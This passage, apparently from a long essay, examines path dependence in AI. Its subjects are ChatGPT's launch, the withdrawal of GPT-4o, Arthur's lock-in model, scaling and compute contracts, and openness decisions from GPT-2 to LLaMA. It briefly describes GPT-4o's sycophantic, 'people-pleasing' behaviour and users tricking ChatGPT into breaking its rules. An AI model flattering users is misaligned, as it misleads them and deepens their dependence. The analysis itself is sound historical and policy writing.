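The launch was still a deliberate decision. Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on more specialized tools, Forbes reported in a passage that Willison quotes. They revived it in November, after the specialized tools failed to catch on with staff and Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, had drawn enormous interest. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that the executives spent an entire meeting discussing whether to release it. OpenAI was short of chips and saw itself as a maker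 of developer tools. Altman argued for "just trying it", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that he pushed the launch through despite staff concerns that the tool was not ready.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had authority over Altman, apparently was not involved in the decision. Former director Helen Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she sat on the board that dismissed Altman a year later, but her account is consistent with the company treating the launch as minor at the time.

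So Altman knowingly chose to show a demo rather than shelve it. It is harder to say who chose the service that a billion people now use every week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the plan differently from Turley. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that the company had finished training GPT-4 that August and was sure it would change the world. He saw ChatGPT as a way to test the servers and software before GPT-4 came out in March. He did not expect people to love GPT-3.5, since OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use the early version. By his account, then, at least one leader expected to run a very large service, though with a later model.

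Both men may be right about their own intentions. A company can release a demo while some staff plan to close it and its president plans to build on it, and nobody has to choose between these plans until the demo has users.

The larger commitment then built up within a few months. Turley kept expecting interest to die down, but he saw that people were coming back, and "eventually", he said, "we fell into product development mode". The servers kept failing under the load, so OpenAI introduced a paid subscription. Lenny Distilled's *Nick Turley* quotes him as saying it was "just to turn away demand originally". To help set the price, he posted a four-question form on the chat platform Discord. In the same months, OpenAI signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft.

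By then the company could no longer say the demand was a surprise. The service had more than 30 million users two months after the launch, according to a New York Times report that Willison discusses. The company's leaders could have capped it or closed it as planned, but they chose to expand it. By Turley's account, they made that choice through a series of repairs and never compared it with shutting the demo down. Their purpose was smaller than creating a mass service, but they came closer than Cerf did to making a full decision, because they knew roughly how big the service was before they committed themselves.

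Some review of the "real" version still took place. Brockman says that OpenAI waited about six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. But that delay concerned a new model, and by its release in March 2023 OpenAI was no longer deciding whether to offer the general public an all-purpose chatbot.

### How the launch set a pattern

Competition influenced OpenAI before anyone else. According to Willison's summary of a New York Times report, the company released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. The people who built ChatGPT put more weight on learning how the public would use it. The two motives are compatible, since a company that fears being second has a reason to learn from a public release.

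The launch then gave OpenAI's rivals the same fear. Fortune reported that Google declared an internal "code red", and within months Google and Microsoft had released their own chatbots, Bard and Bing Chat. Each company could justify its release by reasoning that the public already had such a system, without having to conclude that these systems were ready for the public.

OpenAI had reasoned similarly about its own earlier models. John Schulman, a cofounder, told Heaven that models prone to making things up were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT "should be good to go" if it was better than those. A company that follows this rule honestly will not release anything worse than what is on the market. But the baseline changes with each release, and the rule never requires the company to ask whether earlier releases met a standard suited to their eventual use. A company that wants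 a stricter standard has to withhold a product that may be safer than the ones its customers can get elsewhere.

Meanwhile, companies put chatbots to more demanding uses. Microsoft added its chatbot to a search engine, where people expect facts. Agarwal remarked that a single false answer from Google or Microsoft had become a big issue because their chatbots were "meant to be search engines", and that search needs very different behavior from a "playful chatbot". Many other companies also copied OpenAI's price of $20 a month, and Willison quotes Turley wondering what would have happened if OpenAI had charged more.

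ChatGPT's success probably affected the timing of these events most, because it made waiting look risky, but it was not their only cause. Stable Diffusion had already shown that a company could release a powerful model to the public and be rewarded for it, and Google might have released a chatbot before long anyway.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried to withdraw one of the models in ChatGPT, though never ChatGPT itself. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model most people had been using, from every plan except the most expensive. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley told Heath that the aim was simplicity, because ordinary users did not want to choose from a list of models.

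Users protested immediately. "I lost my friend overnight," one wrote on Reddit, and another said that talking to GPT-5 felt like cheating. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Turley called the removal "a miss" and said he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model. He also promised notice before any future retirement. The company was responding to a vocal minority rather than a loss of customers, since overall use of ChatGPT was still growing.

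OpenAI (2026) announced the second attempt on January 29 and carried it out on February 13. The company said that by then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure somewhat understates users' attachment to the model, because most users were on the free plan and could not choose it. If the percentage is of the 800 million users ChatGPT had the previous November, it equals 800,000 people, eight times the highest guess for how many would use ChatGPT in its first week.

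Before it could retire GPT-4o, OpenAI adjusted the personality of two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Business customers who had built their own versions of ChatGPT on GPT-4o kept it until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026), and software developers could keep using it with no end date.

OpenAI reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 in about a day. Removing the model itself, after more than a year of use, took six months from the first attempt, although a replacement was ready and the company owned every copy. Part of the difficulty came from the model's known tendency to flatter users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its "people-pleasing" style. Some users surely missed its warmth or its help with creative writing,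 but a model that flatters people is also likely to be harder to take away from them. OpenAI was still able to withdraw GPT-4o, though doing so had become slow and difficult.

### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote the classic defense of this approach in a 1959 article on the science of "muddling through". He argued against the textbook method of policymaking, in which officials rank their goals, analyze every alternative and choose the best. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* summarizes his objections. Officials cannot rank goals in the abstract, because people disagree about them and often discover what they want only when they face a particular choice. Someone who favors a new railway as a cure for traffic may also want the railway for its own sake. Officials also don't have time to analyze every option.

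According to Lindblom, officials in practice compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. He called this "successive limited comparisons" and thought it was generally the better method. Officials know a good deal about the present policy, so they can predict the effects of a small change far better than those of a large one. They can also get people with different philosophies to agree on a step.

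OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and improving them in response to use, also because problems are hard to foresee. Jan Leike, who then led its alignment team, told Heaven that it is very hard to anticipate a system's real safety problems before people use it. Turley makes a stronger claim in his conversation with Rachitsky. He says that the makers of an ordinary product know what it can do and only have to find out whether people like it, while the makers of an AI model discover its abilities and risks by watching people use it. If so, delaying a launch would not make it safer, because the faults would stay hidden until people used the model.

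There is a good deal of truth in this argument. In the weeks after launch, users found many ways to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, and OpenAI added them to the data it used to train and test later models. A group of 200 paid testers would not have found as many. But it only supports releasing a system to enough people to learn from, which may be far fewer than everyone who wants it.

Lindblom's method and OpenAI's both depend on people being able to undo a step once they know its effects. A small step is safe because the next one can correct it. Where Collingridge's dilemma applies, people learn the effects too late to correct them, so many small steps are no safer than a single large one.

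Cerf's choice fails this test. He made it in 1977, and the address shortage became clear around 1990. Changing the address length would have been easy for the first few years, while the network was still a research project, but it was very difficult by 1990.

OpenAI learned what was wrong with GPT-4o while it could still replace the model, but it then needed six months to move its users to the replacement.

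Some of ChatGPT's effects are easier to correct than others. If it gives a false answer or users find a way around its safeguards, OpenAI can fix the problem in a later version, and often has. Emotional dependence takes much longer to become apparent, and by then closing the service would do little to reduce it, since users could switch to a rival's chatbot the same day. When Turley said in August 2025 that people's attachment to a model had surprised him, ChatGPT had been open for almost three years and had 700 million weekly users.

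## How spending on larger models became hard to reverse

Network operators kept using IPv4 partly because every other network used it. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model of how this kind of early lead can decide a contest between two technologies. His model provides one possible reason why AI companies might keep buying more and more computing power even if another approach would have served them better. A simpler explanation is that they want the computing power, and distinguishing between these explanations takes some care.

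### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology gets better as more people adopt it, because its makers gain experience and its users can share suppliers and trained staff.

Suppose that a buyer's own preference is worth 10, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. To a buyer who prefers B, technology A is worth the number of people who have adopted A, while B is worth 10 plus the number who have adopted B. That buyer switches to A once

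A's lead > preference ÷ gain per adopter = 10 ÷ 1 = 10.

From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same holds for B if B gets ahead.

Suppose there are 100 buyers, 50 who prefer technology A and 50 who prefer technology B. If the two groups arrive alternately, neither technology ever leads by more than 1, and they split the market equally. If 11 people who prefer A happen to come first, A leads by 11 and the other 89 buyers choose it too, and the same happens with B if 11 people who prefer B come first. Only the order in which the buyers arrive differs between the three cases.

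When buyers arrive at random, the lead is equally likely to move up or down by 1 with each purchase, and Arthur showed that one technology is certain to win eventually. With these numbers, that takes 121 buyers on average. An early lead of 5 raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, so a few early purchases can strongly affect which technology wins, though the buyers have no reason to consider this.

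The two technologies in this example are equally good, so it hardly matters which one wins. It does matter in another of Arthur's examples, where all the buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone afterwards, because B never gets the adopters that would improve it. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with the same number. As with Kahn's railway travelers, no buyer made a mistake, but their separate choices led to a worse result in the long run.

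### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applied the model to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. Most of the world's nuclear power stations have one. In the early 1950s engineers had several serious candidates, including reactors that used gas or heavy water, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. The U.S. Navy needed an engine that would fit in a submarine, so Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor program, chose a compact light-water design. The *Nautilus* went to sea with it in 1955.

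The American government then wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, to keep up with Britain and the Soviet Union. It gave the job to Rickover, whose staff adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices. They lost heavily but gained experience and orders. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

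Rickover had the authority to choose a reactor, and he did compare types, since the Navy put a sodium-cooled one in its next nuclear submarine. But to the extent that his choice also settled what the world's power stations would use, he made it for the narrower purpose of powering submarines.

Cowan reported that many engineers thought light water inferior to the alternatives. That is hard to prove, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, and its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. The delay gives little reason to think gas-cooled reactors would have been a better choice, although Britain's program could not draw on the experience of other countries.

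Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). An early accident may determine which technology wins without leaving anyone worse off, and people may later regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is a market failure only if people knew at the time of a better option that was feasible and worth the expense, and they found hardly any convincing cases. They had already disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. August Dvorak helped produce much of the evidence that the rival keyboard he designed was better, and a 1956 government test found no advantage that would justify retraining typists.

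They also argued that the owner of a better technology can profit by getting people to adopt it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of B could pay the first buyer 6 to choose B over A, and each later buyer a little less. B would catch up after 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63, and by the hundredth adoption each buyer would be 14 better off than with A. But this remedy works only if someone owns B, knows the payoffs in advance and can charge later buyers. The reactor companies did not know the payoffs, and the ones that subsidized early buyers were selling light-water reactors.

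### Staw's experiment on escalating investment

People may also stick with a course because they have already spent money on it. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students, who each played the financial vice president of an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then gave each student five years of results in which the chosen division did either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

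Students who had chosen a division and seen it fail gave it an average of $13.1 million in research money. Those who saw the same failure but had not chosen the division gave it $9.4 million, and the two groups whose division had succeeded gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million. Any greater need for research money in a weak division can't explain the $3.6 million gap between the first two groups, because both saw identical figures. The students who had chosen the division apparently wanted to justify their choice.

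The finding has held up only partly. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) ran seven similar comparisons, some about advertising and product design, with 365 people and found little sign of the effect. A pooled analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that personal responsibility does increase escalation overall. The effect is probably real but varies with the setting, and experiments in which students spend imaginary money are weak evidence of how executives who answer to a board behave.

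### From GPT-2 to power contracts

Scaling is the strategy of training larger models with more data and more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, came in four sizes, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. The following January Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which described the pattern precisely. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts text, and found that

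loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power used in training, if the company divides it well between a bigger model and more text. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an improvement of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

Those returns are poor but predictable. A company could train some small models, extend the trend in their results, and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying for it. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020.

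In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that the recipe was partly wrong. Companies had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat its earlier 280-billion-parameter model using the same computing power for training. Other companies could adopt the correction in their next models because it needed no new equipment.

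When GPT-3 and GPT-4 were trained, costs were still low enough for a company to reconsider after every model. Outside estimates put GPT-3's training cost at around $5 million, and Sam Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Reversing course became harder when companies began reserving computing capacity for models they had not yet designed, instead of paying for one training run at a time. Data centers take years to build, and the companies that build them want a commitment from a customer before borrowing the money.

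When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, with $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. In April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. That month Anthropic also arranged for Google and Broadcom to supply it from 2027 to 2031 with chips that draw about 3.5 gigawatts.

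The contracts for power last longest. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that some of Anthropic's run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. One such contract could therefore cover four successive sets of chips. Each time a lease ends during the contract, the company will have to decide whether to pay for new chips when it must pay for the power anyway, which favors renewing.

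### What the companies have promised to pay

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its offering documents give the clearest view so far of what a frontier AI company owes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total in the November 2 version at about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud alone had grown by $6.8 billion in the week since the first filing. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

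Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments. After that year, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. Its customers have promised much less. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

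Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion it has committed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, just under a quarter, is under agreements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier getting financing or a permit. Only $4.3 billion of this is due in the first year. With some exceptions, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

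Anthropic's contract with SpaceX may be its easiest large contract to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's computing clusters until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, but InterCapital notes that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, about a tenth of the full price. The notice clause also creates a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX owns a rival AI developer and could end the contract itself.

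Anthropic owns little of the infrastructure it depends on. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings, and Global Data Center Hub observes that they can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay. Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a credit line in Amazon's accounts that opens to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Broadcom's financing covers chip rent through $42 billion of notes at 9 percent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest compounds, so a balance left unpaid for eight years would double. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic tried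 to shrink, it would therefore have to negotiate with suppliers that are also its shareholders and lenders.

Shrinking would not ruin Anthropic immediately. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had $131 billion on hand in October. Its share offering raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these sums would cover a little over two years of its commitments if it had no revenue and no other costs. Anthropic might also be able to pass unwanted computing capacity to someone else, if its contracts allow that. Short-term computing power currently costs much more than the same capacity under a long contract, so buyers should be easy to find. They would be harder to find in a slump, when Anthropic would most want to get out of its commitments.

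OpenAI has announced larger figures, but they are less firm. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including roughly $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. Other announced plans were not yet binding, such as Nvidia's letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the change was smaller than it looks, but OpenAI plainly did not regard the full $1.4 trillion as money it owed.

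### Evidence against lock-in

Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has provided some of the strongest evidence that AI companies are not stuck with ever larger models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how the loss of Anthropic's models has changed over time in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan holds that recent gains in ability have come mostly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available when they came out.

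Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, the company's reasoning model, but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The companies measure loss on different texts, and Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way, so small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, can improve a model a good deal without further scaling of pretraining.

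By a rough calculation, such a training run costs little compared with the contracts. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, averages 40 percent of that, and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for about 70 such runs. Presumably the bulk of that money went to experiments, training runs that never led to a product, and a few bigger models. Another forum user, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more.

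So the companies have committed themselves to computing power, but they remain fairly free to choose how to use it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes their shift from larger pretraining runs to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computing power on each answer. They could make that change quickly because the same chips do both jobs. In Arthur's terms, the new method started with most of the lead that the old one had built up. A method that needed quite different hardware would not have that advantage. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips, and $900 billion of contracts seems likely to strengthen that effect.

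Algorithmic progress does not imply that the companies could now manage with less computing power. McCandlish, who also moved to Anthropic, stressed that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, and reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at the higher price, in addition to its long-term contracts. A company that pays extra for more capacity still wants it, so the cost of leaving is not yet its only reason to stay on course. Whether its contracts lock it in will become clear only when it wants less capacity than it has ordered.

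Investors' behavior in the fall of 2026 hints at how that might happen. They sold shares tied to AI, and major American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic's shares still closed 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and the company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News describes as a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors had become warier of AI companies but were still financing one of the most heavily committed.

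A longer retreat could cancel some of the building, since part of the $213.8 billion depends on suppliers being able to borrow. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticizes recent accounts of gradual AI risk for including feedback that strengthens a trend but not feedback that slows it. Lenders provide this slowing feedback when they refuse loans, but they can more easily prevent a new contract than release a company from those it has already signed.

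### Scaling as a deliberate bet

Many of the people who began scaling say they did so deliberately. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he became Anthropic's chief executive, has said he described the idea in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that raw computing power, plenty of good data and a suitable training goal mattered far more than clever methods. People's accounts of their own foresight deserve some suspicion after a success, but OpenAI also stated its plans at the time. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company to raise money from investors and said it would need to invest "billions of dollars" in computing, staff and supercomputers.

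OpenAI's leaders therefore chose scaling with the authority to do so, knowing that it would be expensive. They knew of alternatives, because the organization was also working on robotics and on agents that played video games, and they could easily have turned back. They therefore decided, in the full sense, on a strategy costing billions. It is much less clear that anyone in 2019 foresaw one costing hundreds of billions. By 2024 Amodei expected something close to that, and told an interviewer that training a model might cost $10 billion or even $100 billion within about three years. Judging by Kaplan's figures, Amodei predicted the scale of the spending better than its results.

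Scaling was less of a bet for the companies that followed. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and later left to start his own company, said in a 2025 interview that companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew more data and computing power would give them a better model, while research might give them nothing. These companies resemble Arthur's buyers more than Staw's students. Staw found that people put in more money after bad news, to justify themselves, but the AI companies mostly increased their spending after good results. When larger pretraining runs began to disappoint, they moved money to another method.

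Anthropic's leaders also decided on their contracts in the full sense. They knew the total, since they had to report it. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that the company must order capacity years before it knows the demand. If it ordered too little, customers would go to competitors, and if it ordered too much, it might be unable to pay. He said that it planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expected, so that it could still meet its obligations. If his account is accurate, the company foresaw the risks and compared alternatives. But a chief executive has a reason to sound prudent in public, and nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

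Amodei, however, was comparing larger orders with smaller ones, not with a decision to stop competing at the frontier. Anthropic's founders have the authority to make that decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company they control has 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, although an independent trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the document as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and arguing that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research.

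Nobody decided how much the industry would spend. Each company took its rivals' spending as given and ordered what it needed to keep up, and no company or regulator had authority over the total. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a partial substitute for that authority. AI developers would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not pass one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied that loss alone would make a poor limit, but he supported the aim of pacing development. A company that stopped at such a limit could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, but under its contracts it would still owe Google and Amazon for capacity it had ordered to train something larger.

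## How AI companies became more open or more closed, release by release

A company cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them, because other people hold copies, but it can release withheld weights later if it changes its mind. Other commitments are easier to reverse than an open release. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and OpenAI managed to withdraw GPT-4o in six months.

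This difference makes it easy for a company to decide how open to be one model at a time. Withholding a model feels safe partly because the company can still release it later. Each model also has different abilities and competitors, so the company seldom has to state a general policy. Meanwhile, every release leads outside developers to expect another and gives the company a public model to compare the next one with.

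When several developers decide separately, the boldest of them settles the matter for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that 20 developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

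1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88,

or 88 percent, although 18 of the 20 would typically hold back. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. One that sees the others holding back may do the same, but after the first release the rest have less reason to wait.

Openness comes in degrees. A company can publish a model's weights, training code, data or a paper about the model, or it can keep all of these private and sell access over the internet. Companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the standard definition of open source requires.

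### OpenAI's early plans

OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Their statement, quoted by Fortune (2015), said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that the organization would share any patents with the world. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but neither document promised to release every model.

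Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever was already planning for less openness. In an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he responded to a blog post which argued that open AI could be dangerous. He took seriously the worry that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should benefit from the result, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Elon Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after Musk sued the company. In a part of the email that VentureBeat quotes, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

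The email is strong evidence that at least one founder foresaw the change, but it was private. A researcher deciding whether to join in 2016 would have seen only the public statement. OpenAI told the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. This was the closest it came to a general policy, but the charter did not specify what would count as a sufficient concern or who would judge.

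Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyer had told the court that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source wording, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

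### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019. It published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions (124 million parameters) because it feared people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It acknowledged that other laboratories could reproduce the work, and said it would discuss its approach again in six months.

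In May it released the second version, with 355 million parameters. It now called the approach "staged release" and hoped to use it for later models. The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed in August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain over the 774-million version, which was already public, made it more inclined to release the full model. But the gain was small only because OpenAI compared the full model with its most recent release. Compared with the 355-million version, released in May, the gain was 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 that OpenAI cited.

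The full release was probably still reasonable. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and in August two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

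### From GPT-3 to gpt-oss

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a paid interface and kept the weights on its own servers instead of releasing them in stages. It gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and the company could cut off customers who misused it. OpenAI applied these reasons to GPT-3, not to every model, and continued to publish the weights of some models with narrower uses, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, in 2022.

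In October 2022 Sam Altman considered opening a language model again. In an email quoted by Willison (2026), he told OpenAI's board that the company had been having "extensive discussions around open source strategy". He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion) or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. In a text message that year, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show", according to techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. Altman's email shows that OpenAI's leaders did discuss openness as a general question, and that they could favor an open model for commercial reasons that had little to do with the public benefit in the founding statement.

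In March 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, both of which the GPT-3 paper had given. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much, because it made no sense to open-source something that would become extremely powerful. He also said that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. In 2016 he had expected OpenAI to become less open, but he had argued for this only on safety grounds.

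Chinese competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness. OpenAI had said that it could not release open models partly because Chinese companies would use them to improve their own, as Fortune (2025) recounts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. Altman soon said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", a remark Newsio (2025) also reports. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced the same day. Altman explained that otherwise the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*.

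OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety tests, and Altman noted that nobody could pull the weights back afterwards. OpenAI staff trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The altered model stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety framework classed as high risk. The staff also found that it was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. This second comparison, like the one for GPT-2, depended on what others had already released, whereas the framework's limit was fixed.

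OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed. Its release page for July to early November 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra and several smaller models, none described as open-weight. A spokesperson said in July that open source was part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the company had not explained how that would work.

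### LLaMA, the leak and Llama 2

Meta's move to open weights was partly accidental. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta shared case by case under a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and soon anyone could download them.

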